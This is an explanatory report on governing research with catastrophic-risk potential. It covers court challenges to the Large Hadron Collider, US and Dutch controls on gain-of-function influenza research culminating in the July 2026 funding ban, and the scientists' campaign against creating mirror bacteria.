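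A plaintiff in Germany argued that the state's duty to protect life obliged it to use its membership of CERN to stop the collider experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010. It held that she had not coherently explained how the collisions could cause the disaster she feared, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. The court reasoned that if the scale of the feared harm excused her from explaining this, people could block any research by imagining a sufficiently terrible result. In October 2012 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster rejected a related claim. It found that the science at the time gave no reason to expect the harm, so the government had not breached its duty.

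The German judges came closest to deciding whether the fear was reasonable. No court held a trial at which experts from both sides answered questions about the physics.

### Balancing an infinite harm

The opponents needed a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until a court can hold a full trial. US judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much a wrong order would harm each side. Some courts have used a sliding scale, where greater harm makes up for a weaker case. In one version, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips "sharply" in her favour.

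An injunction against the LHC would have idled thousands of people and a machine worth billions of dollars, and delayed discoveries for years. The plaintiffs said that everybody might die without one. Johnson found a 1946 case that supports taking even a small chance of death seriously. A federal appeals court sided with a Kentucky railway that wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. A landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train, but the judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

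Applied literally to extinction, that principle makes the balancing test useless. If the loss counts as infinite, so does its expected cost, even for a chance of one in a trillion:

0.000000000001 × ∞ = ∞.

Every other probability above zero gives the same answer, so the judge cannot distinguish a serious danger from a far-fetched one. CERN could also reply that its research has some tiny chance of one day saving humanity. Both sides of the balance would then be infinite, and the judge could not weigh one against the other.

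Putting a finite price on extinction, such as Posner's $600 trillion, keeps the expected loss from being infinite, but the result still depends on guesses. Assuming a risk of one in 10 million per year, Posner calculated that RHIC would have a net loss of $100 million. Johnson lowered Posner's value for each life from $50,000 to $35,000 and raised the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million, which changed the result to a net gain of $1.1 billion.

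In November 2008 the US Supreme Court made preliminary injunctions harder to get. It ruled in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a case about naval sonar, that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Under that rule, a plaintiff who shows only a one-in-a-million chance of extinction loses before the judge considers the size of the loss. This protects research from lawsuits over imaginary disasters, but it also prevents opponents from getting a preliminary injunction against a risk that Kent would consider thousands of times too high.

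### Judging the reviewers instead of the physics

Even if a judge considered the evidence, she would depend on the experts whose work was in dispute. Ellis thought that even well-educated physicists from other fields might be unable to follow the dense-star paper.

Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine the people who gave the assurances. Judges would ask how new the theory is, how often its experts have changed their minds, and how many calculations and observations could be wrong. They would also ask whether the group discourages doubters and whether the reviewers gain from a favourable answer. Courts are used to questions of this kind, and they can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

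Johnson thought CERN did badly on this test. Its own physicists had written most of the 2008 assurances, and Giddings had obtained a visiting post there before he began the work. Johnson compared this to a drug company relying on its employees to declare a new drug safe. Physicists also remembered that Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion, and that many of their colleagues had lost their jobs.

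Earlier safety assurances also had a mixed record. The 1999 panel had said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that string theory later undermined the assumptions behind such claims. The astronomical evidence could also have been wrong. Giddings and Mangano cited a single 2007 paper for five of the eight white dwarfs, and its authors had no reason to expect that anyone would use their measurements to decide whether a machine might destroy the Earth.

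The errors at RHIC are the best evidence for Johnson's approach. Nobody needs to understand strangelets to see that an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth is not reassuring. A lawyer could have shown this in an afternoon of questioning before the collider started.

But Johnson was too harsh about the track record. He listed evaporation as an argument CERN had abandoned, but Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate and used the argument from dense stars as a backup. Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments. If a court counted each new argument against a laboratory, the laboratory would have a reason to stop looking for more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also acknowledges that a changing safety case does not mean the LHC is dangerous.

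A more serious weakness is that the test addresses only P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed. Bias, haste and untested theory all raise that chance, but a judge can learn almost nothing from them about how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed. The physicists who concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air were right, but they would have failed Johnson's test badly. The people who understand a project at the frontier of a science are usually the people who want to do it, so a judge who looked only at the reviewers would stop safe projects as readily as dangerous ones.

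The German court's requirement would provide part of what is missing. Courts could require a plaintiff to explain how the disaster would happen, in enough detail for physicists to criticise it, and then show that no independent reviewer had checked the developer's answer. The natural remedy would be a pause for an outside review, not a permanent ban. Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC. Governments that pay for a collider could also require an independent review from the start, when it would cause less delay.

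### How the laboratories answered their critics

Unlike the Manhattan Project, Brookhaven and CERN published their safety reviews, which allowed Kent to find the mistakes. CERN also answered its critics, though selectively. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, calculated that a black hole from the LHC might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. CERN asked Hermann Nicolai, a physicist at a Max Planck institute, to comment, and he found Rössler's argument invalid and inconsistent. In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued more cautiously that the work on dense stars left some risk. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that he had applied a formula inconsistently, but they did not address his separate point that very small black holes might pass through a white dwarf.

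Professional bodies in the United States and Britain endorsed CERN's conclusions. In a talk at CERN that August, Ellis called the opponents "nuts", and the physicist Brian Cox used a cruder word. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who took the fears about RHIC seriously, had complained in 2000 that many colleagues cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively.

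Ellis told his audience that the best answer was to get the LHC working, since everyone would know within weeks that the reviewers had been right. But a few weeks of safe running could not prove them right, because by Giddings and Mangano's own calculations a stable black hole would grow unnoticed for a very long time. The LHC broke down that September, before its first collisions, when an electrical fault released a large amount of helium and tore part of the machine from the tunnel floor.

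Plaga had suggested raising the collision energy in small steps as a precaution. CERN ended up doing something similar because a bad electrical connection had caused a breakdown that delayed the LHC by more than a year. It restarted the LHC in November 2009, ran it at half the planned energy from March 2010, and came close to full energy only in 2015. None of the lawsuits delayed the LHC. It has not produced any detectable black holes.

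## Engineered influenza viruses and research funding

Opponents of research that makes viruses more dangerous have mostly pressured the agencies that fund it, and they have had more success than opponents of particle colliders, who went to court and lost. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability. The disputed experiments make a virus spread more easily among mammals or cause worse disease. Scientists do these experiments to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from the laboratory, or that someone could copy it as a weapon.

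### What extinction would require

Most experts treat the worst case as a global catastrophe. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, about 3% of everyone then alive. If a new strain infected every person on Earth and killed 60% of them, 3.2 billion people would survive. Even a virus that killed 99.9% would leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000 survivors.

To cause extinction, a virus would have to reach remote islands and other isolated groups, kill people with widely differing immune systems, and keep spreading after everyone had started to isolate. Influenza is poorly suited to this because it makes people ill within days, which alerts others to the outbreak. Extinction is more plausible if someone designs a pathogen that spreads for months without symptoms, or releases several pathogens at once. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 covers engineered pandemics of every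 kind, including attacks.

Nobody has data on how often a pandemic would end in human extinction. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one in 10,000 pandemics from this kind of research would cause human extinction.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By 2011 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died, although doctors may have missed mild cases. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result with a hybrid virus. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects.

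The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, read both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this, but the journals delayed publication while governments discussed the papers.

In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. Officials had also found no workable way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome.

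On the day the board met, the government issued its first general policy on research that could be misused. The policy let officials require a plan to reduce the risk and, if milder measures failed, classify the research or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). But the experiments the board was reviewing were already finished, so only the information could still be restricted.

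In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments of this kind, to give governments time to respond. It lasted a year. American scientists then waited for new federal funding rules, which came in February 2013 and covered H5N1 and 14 other agents (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013, *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*). As in 1974, the scientists kept to a voluntary halt, and this time they also decided when to end it.

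### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government used export controls, which applied regardless of who had funded the research. European Union rules require a licence to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses, or the knowledge needed to produce them. In April 2012 the government told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his paper to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received the licence within days.

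Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and the hospital argued that the paper qualified. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem disagreed, reasoning that the work had a practical aim and that the paper went beyond what other scientists had published. Virologists worried that the ruling could let a government stop them from publishing almost anything about a listed pathogen.

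In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish. The court held that the hospital had no remaining interest in the case because the government had granted the licence.

An export licence requirement could restrict privately funded laboratories as easily as public ones, but it applies only when information leaves the European Union, after the virus has been made.

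### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In the summer of 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that its staff had possibly exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax and, in a separate accident, had sent another laboratory a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause applied to research that made these viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily among mammals through respiratory droplets, according to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*.

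The government asked scientists with projects already under way to stop voluntarily. Kawaoka said he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about current ones, according to NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). The pause halted 21 projects at first, but NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, introduced a special review for experiments likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus. Klotz and Koblentz, two scientists who advise an arms control group, considered the review's principles reasonable but wanted a stronger process. The reviewers approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018. The public learned of this only when *Science* reported it in February 2019.

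### A pandemic every thousand years, or every 33 billion

During the pause, scientists tried to calculate how likely such research was to start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published their estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They began with American high-containment laboratories, which had recorded four infections among their workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years. (One laboratory operating for one year is one laboratory-year.) That is a rate of 0.2% per year. Earlier models suggested that an infected worker would have between a 5% and a 60% chance of starting a pandemic, so the yearly chance for one laboratory was

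- at the lower end, 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000;
- at the upper end, 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 1,000.

They put the worst death toll at 1.4 billion. Multiplying that by the upper probability gives

0.001 × 1,400,000,000 = 1,400,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Their lower estimate was 2,000.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that his laboratory would cause a pandemic far less often than once in 33 billion years. Once in 33 billion years is a yearly chance of about 3 in 100 billion, which is between 3 million and 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

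| Assumption | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Which laboratories | High-containment laboratories in general | His own in Rotterdam |
| Past infections | All four count | None involved a virus, so the rate for viruses is lower |
| Extra precautions | Past infection rates already reflect most precautions | Each further precaution reduces the risk again |
| After an infection | 5% to 60% chance of a pandemic | Vaccination, drugs and quarantine would almost certainly stop it |

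Most of the gap comes from how Fouchier treated precautions. If five independent precautions each reduce a risk tenfold, together they reduce it 100,000-fold. But real precautions can fail together. A worker who does not notice a torn glove will not report it, take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected that the laboratories in their data already used some of the same precautions, so Fouchier had counted their benefit twice.

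Past accidents make Fouchier's number hard to believe as a general estimate. Workers caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing infections spread to other people. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to one from the 1950s started a pandemic, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier could fairly answer that his precautions were much better. The four infections that Lipsitch and Inglesby counted are also weak evidence about influenza, because bacteria and a fungus caused them.

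A regulator can't sensibly split the difference between two such numbers, but can ask how much confidence the lower one deserves. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that Fouchier is right, and thinks that otherwise the lowest probability from Lipsitch and Inglesby applies. The formula that Ord and colleagues proposed for colliders then gives

0.999 × 0.00000000003 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001.

The result is about one in 10 million per year, or 140 expected deaths a year at the worst death toll. Fouchier's number barely affects the total. The regulator would do better to demand evidence about the precautions, such as a compulsory record of every accident and near miss, than to ask for a more elaborate calculation.

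NIH commissioned a large risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016. Gryphon mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to calculate absolute risks. The comparison helped NIH decide which experiments needed more scrutiny, but it could not show whether the risk of even the safest one was acceptable.

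### Disputes over what counts

All these rules depended on someone deciding whether an experiment was gain-of-function research. In 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, told NIH that its Chinese collaborators had combined parts of several bat coronaviruses, and it proposed more such work. An NIH committee had to decide whether the funding pause applied, and it let the experiments go ahead despite concerns. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the emails in which those concerns appear, which an advocacy group obtained.

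A case at Boston University in 2022 shows how reasonable people can disagree about the label "gain of function". Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on an early strain of the COVID-19 virus and tested the hybrid in mice. NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, though the hybrid was less lethal than the early strain, as Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out. But it was more lethal than Omicron, so whether it had gained a function depended on which parent virus one compared it with.

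COVID-19 made research on dangerous viruses politically contentious. Some people suspected that the pandemic began in a laboratory in Wuhan, China, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. Funding for the research began to decline, according to The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research*. Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University had passed the government's strictest review for a bird flu study in ferrets, but the project stopped because NIH officials worried about how it would look and advised him to pursue different experiments.

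### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The 2017 review covered only pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly lethal. COVID-19 kills a small share of those it infects, but it spread so widely that it killed millions. In 2022 the advisory board therefore drafted a proposal to extend reviews to less lethal pathogens, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times.

In May 2024, the White House issued a new policy on risky pathogen research. It covered more experiments than before but was narrower than a proposal that many scientists had opposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). One category covered research on a longer list of dangerous agents that someone might misuse. A second category, with stricter review, covered research that might increase a pathogen's potential to cause a pandemic. Zimmer and Mueller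 (2024) wrote that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of substantial new burdens on its members.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that paused "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end funding for such work in "countries of concern" and in other countries with inadequate oversight, and would suspend it everywhere else until the new policy was ready.

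In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards. According to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, and NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and doctors can usually cure it. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

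NIH's statement helps to explain why the list was so broad. Staff at its infectious disease institute had removed projects they judged harmless, and NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. In the statement, which OncoDaily reposted as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's judgement inappropriate. But somebody needed to decide which projects were dangerous, as the staff had tried to do. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, led a letter warning that the suspensions would slow the development of treatments and leave the country more vulnerable to disease.

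### The ban of July 2026

The replacement policy came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. In a statement a week later, NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It is a prohibition on federal funding, not on the research itself. The policy, published by the United States Government (2026), applies to any biological agent if the work aims at, or has a substantial risk of, at least one of seven outcomes:

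1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
4. helping it survive or spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in patients that impairs the health system. Research that might fall under the ban can still receive funding if an independent federal body reviews it and finds that the ban does not apply.

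Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such experiments, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he reads it as forbidding work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Lipsitch, who also wanted tighter control, was less satisfied. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying the policy could turn out to be anything from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy's purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general.

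Lipsitch's complaint is justified. Scientists routinely change which species a virus infects when they adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines. Whether the ban applies then depends on the expected consequences for society, which reviewers should, under a footnote, weigh against possible medical benefits, so two careful committees could reach opposite answers about the same project.

Detailed guidance from the funding agencies might settle such cases. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it, which would be by 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days. In mid-November universities were still waiting for NIH's version, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes. Projects already suspended stay suspended until it arrives.

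### How funding conditions work

The 2026 policy relies on funding conditions, as NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines did in 1976. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposed work could fall under the ban. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, they also write a plan to prevent any dangerous result. The federal review body then has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the plan becomes a condition of the award. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

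The penalties are severe for anyone who depends on grants. An agency can withdraw its money and bar the scientist or the university from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A false declaration might also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. That law lets the government recover up to three times its loss. Universities therefore have a strong reason to monitor their staff, which is useful because the government has few inspectors. They also have a reason to reject harmless projects whose status is unclear.

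The government can impose such conditions quickly, without waiting for Congress, and they can apply to laboratories abroad. The United States had some influence over Fouchier's work in Rotterdam because it helped fund it. But a president can remove the conditions just as quickly. The 2026 policy replaced four earlier ones, issued in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and the next administration can replace it too.

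The largest gap is research at laboratories that receive no federal money. A university that takes federal life sciences grants must report risky work even when someone else pays for it, but the policy only "strongly" encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar controls. Failing to do so may count against them in future applications for federal funding, but a company that never applies has little to lose. Separate federal law requires private laboratories to register if they hold certain listed pathogens, but a newly engineered virus may not be on the list.

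Other countries can pay for the work themselves. The United States avoids paying for dangerous experiments in countries of concern by ending grants there, but gives up its power to set conditions on the research. The policy encourages a worldwide halt, but no treaty requires one.

### Legislation in late 2026

According to the policy itself, a complete ban would need a statute, a point the law firm Jones Day (2026) highlighted in November. Congress has not passed one. The closest bill is Senator Rand Paul's *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create an independent board with binding power over federal funding for high-risk research. A Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 in July 2025. The same committee had approved an earlier version 8 to 1, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through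 Senate homeland security committee* (2025).

PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* shows that the current bill was still on the Senate calendar in mid-2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. It would make the review system harder for a president to abolish, but it would cover only federally funded research.

A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would affect private laboratories by regulating their suppliers. Companies that make custom genetic material for scientists would have to screen both orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. For now, the government is relying on funding conditions here too. From July 2027, scientists with federal grants must buy such material only from suppliers that follow the government's screening rules.

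## Mirror bacteria and the call not to create them

The American funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Some of the biologists who once hoped to make them now lead the campaign against doing so. They went public when they thought the first mirror bacterium was still at least ten years away.

### Mirror molecules and mirror organisms

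Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things overwhelmingly use one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA has right-handed building blocks.

Chemists can make the opposite forms, and doctors already use some of them. The body's enzymes recognise molecules by shape and cannot easily break down a mirror version, so a drug made this way can last longer and is less likely to provoke an immune reaction. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article from the National University of Singapore, gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid.

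The World Health Organization, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), treats mirror organisms as a serious concern and mirror molecules as a minor one, because mirror bacteria, unlike mirror molecules, could reproduce.

### Why ordinary defences might fail

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published the fullest public warning in December 2024, in the *Science* article *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. They expected a mirror bacterium on its own to work like its natural counterpart, and the danger to come from its interactions with other organisms.

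Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh who signed the article, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Ornes (2026) recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Hand changed his mind when he looked at what happens before the body makes antibodies. Immune cells must first detect the bacterium, using receptors that fit molecules of the usual handedness. They then cut up its proteins and display the pieces to other cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

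Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Mirror bacteria might not need the adaptations that most germs use to infect a particular species, so Adamala and colleagues feared for animals and plants as well as people.

Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. But mirror bacteria could use fewer of the nutrients in nature, and nobody knows for certain whether their resistance to viruses and predators would outweigh this disadvantage.

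Adamala and colleagues could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". That would be at least a global catastrophe. They did not predict human extinction, and they gave no probability. But extinction is easier to imagine here than with influenza, because a bacterium that lived in soil and wild animals could reach isolated people without a human carrier and also destroy their crops.

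Medicine might save some people. The WHO expects a few existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria and thinks scientists should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines, but probably could not protect every threatened species. Scientists could also design a mirror bacterium to depend on something found only in laboratories. Adamala and colleagues oppose creating even this version, because evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard and another scientist could deliberately remove it.

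### How the would-be developers changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger in 1992, after another team made the first mirror protein. Few biologists took it seriously, because a whole mirror organism seemed remote.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose adventurous projects for the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes that everybody there "thought this was cool" and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European public funders supported related projects.

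Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror bacteria. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who could find no flaw in Esvelt's reasoning. By early 2024 a growing group was asking specialists to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

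Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined the group and was embarrassed that she had not raised the risks first. Glass began to feel ill as he went through the arguments, because they implied that much of his work over 20 years could be helping to bring about a catastrophe. People from outside the field had raised the risks before anyone had built much, whereas nobody outside the Manhattan Project ever checked its scientists' work on the ignition problem.

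The article in *Science* had 38 authors from nine countries, and a 299-page technical report accompanied it. The authors included Adamala and Glass, the geneticists George Church and Craig Venter, and two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. They disclosed that creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them. They recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue that goal and that funders refuse to support it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins for such a cell, but proposed no new limits on mirror molecules for medicine and other research. They gave up relatively little by renouncing the organism, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without it.

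It is hard to be sure that everyone has stopped trying to create mirror bacteria. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman knew of no researchers doing so when they wrote *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025). But in a study for the research organisation RAND, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a working mirror cell. Both accounts can be true if those laboratories have since dropped the goal, but no inspectorate exists to check whether they have.

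### Declarations and one funding ban

In 2025 scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the conference on recombinant DNA held there. Think Global Health reports that participants signed an entreaty against making mirror organisms until later studies show "convincingly" that the risks would not be severe. This is a strict version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein's objection that inaction has its own risks is weak here, because mirror organisms offer little that chemists cannot get by other means.

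The proof that the call requires may be impossible to obtain. The Straits Times article points out that nobody can confirm some of the predictions, such as that mirror bacteria would spread unchecked in the environment, without making the bacteria. In practice, this may therefore be a call never to create them, although its signatories left room for new evidence.

A 2025 meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris brought further support for controls. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which can only advise, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" in *Mirror Life* and suggested a global forum to agree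 on limits.

Few organisations with funding or legal power have gone as far as the call not to create mirror bacteria. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and some other private funders in the United States have promised not to fund work towards mirror organisms. Those promises matter, but foundations can reverse them, and scientists can look for other funders.

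The United States appears to be the only country with a binding rule, the July 2026 funding ban. The ban was so recent that Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote that governments had not set out a response in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, published 11 days after the date on the policy. The ban does not cover privately funded work or most purely computational research, so a federally funded scientist may still design a dangerous organism on a computer.

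### Promising not to build one, whatever others do

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, has tried to turn the scientists' warning into policy. Cuéllar and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, compare mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. When governments first discussed controlling atomic energy at the United Nations in 1946, one country already had the bomb and others wanted it. No country has mirror bacteria to give up, and the bacteria have no obvious civilian or military value. Carnegie now convenes an international group preparing recommendations on where to set limits. Its four co-chairs include Chenli Liu, who heads a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

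Kalra and colleagues at RAND argue that governments cannot handle mirror bacteria as they handle most dangers. If regulators wait for an accident, they may be too late, because containment might become impossible after the first successful experiment. Waiting for signs that someone is close to creating the bacteria is also unsafe, since few such signs are reliable. The team therefore wants governments to pursue legislation, treaties and talks with China in parallel now. It advises against secrecy, which would be hard to maintain and might make other countries suspect a weapons programme.

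They recommend that the United States commit itself not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. The reasoning behind nuclear arsenals does not apply to an organism that nobody could aim. Nuclear states justify their arsenals by the need to deter one another, and fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, but a second mirror bacterium would not protect Americans from the first and would create another opportunity for a leak. A public promise could also reassure a rival that it was not in a race.

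The promise would not stop a government that wrongly believed it could control mirror bacteria as a weapon, a motive Kalra and colleagues consider possible. Other countries also could not simply trust the promise, since the Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and secretly kept developing them. The RAND strategy therefore also calls for monitoring and verification, which will be harder to arrange than the promise.

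### Objections to the warning

David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, though he found the technical report more reasoned. According to the American Association of Immunologists, he complained that the article said too little about how the immune system might respond, what makes a germ dangerous, and how many drugs doctors have. Other critics point out that certain cell-surface sugars already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both.

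The signatories accept part of this. Some immune defences depend less on handedness, and it is uncertain whether the cells that swallow bacteria could kill mirror ones. The evidence on drugs is less favourable to Perrin, as computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert there, told Ireland that scientists should now test whether the immune system would miss mirror bacteria. They could learn a good deal from mirror molecules without making an organism, so both sides have reason to want these experiments.

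Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that anyone can assess the risk yet. He told Ornes that as a threat to humanity it was "about position 382 on my list", though he wants the discussion to continue. Many of the people who would have to apply any rules are unsure too. At an October 2025 workshop in Washington, the organisers polled about 125 scientists, biosafety officers, policy analysts and others. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"*, give the results:

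| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How risky would it be to create mirror life? | Don't know 36%, slightly 3%, moderately 27%, very 18%, extremely 16%, not at all 0% |
| Should research aimed at creating it be prohibited at this stage? | Yes 27%, no 31%, unsure 42% |
| Should governments already be considering regulation? | Yes 80%, no 6%, unsure 14% |

The poll is poor evidence about the biology, because few of the voters can have been experts on immunity. It suggests that the agreement among the 38 authors had not spread far by then. But uncertainty is a weaker argument against a ban here than it would be for a useful technology, because someone who sees little use for an organism that might kill most people has a good reason not to create it.

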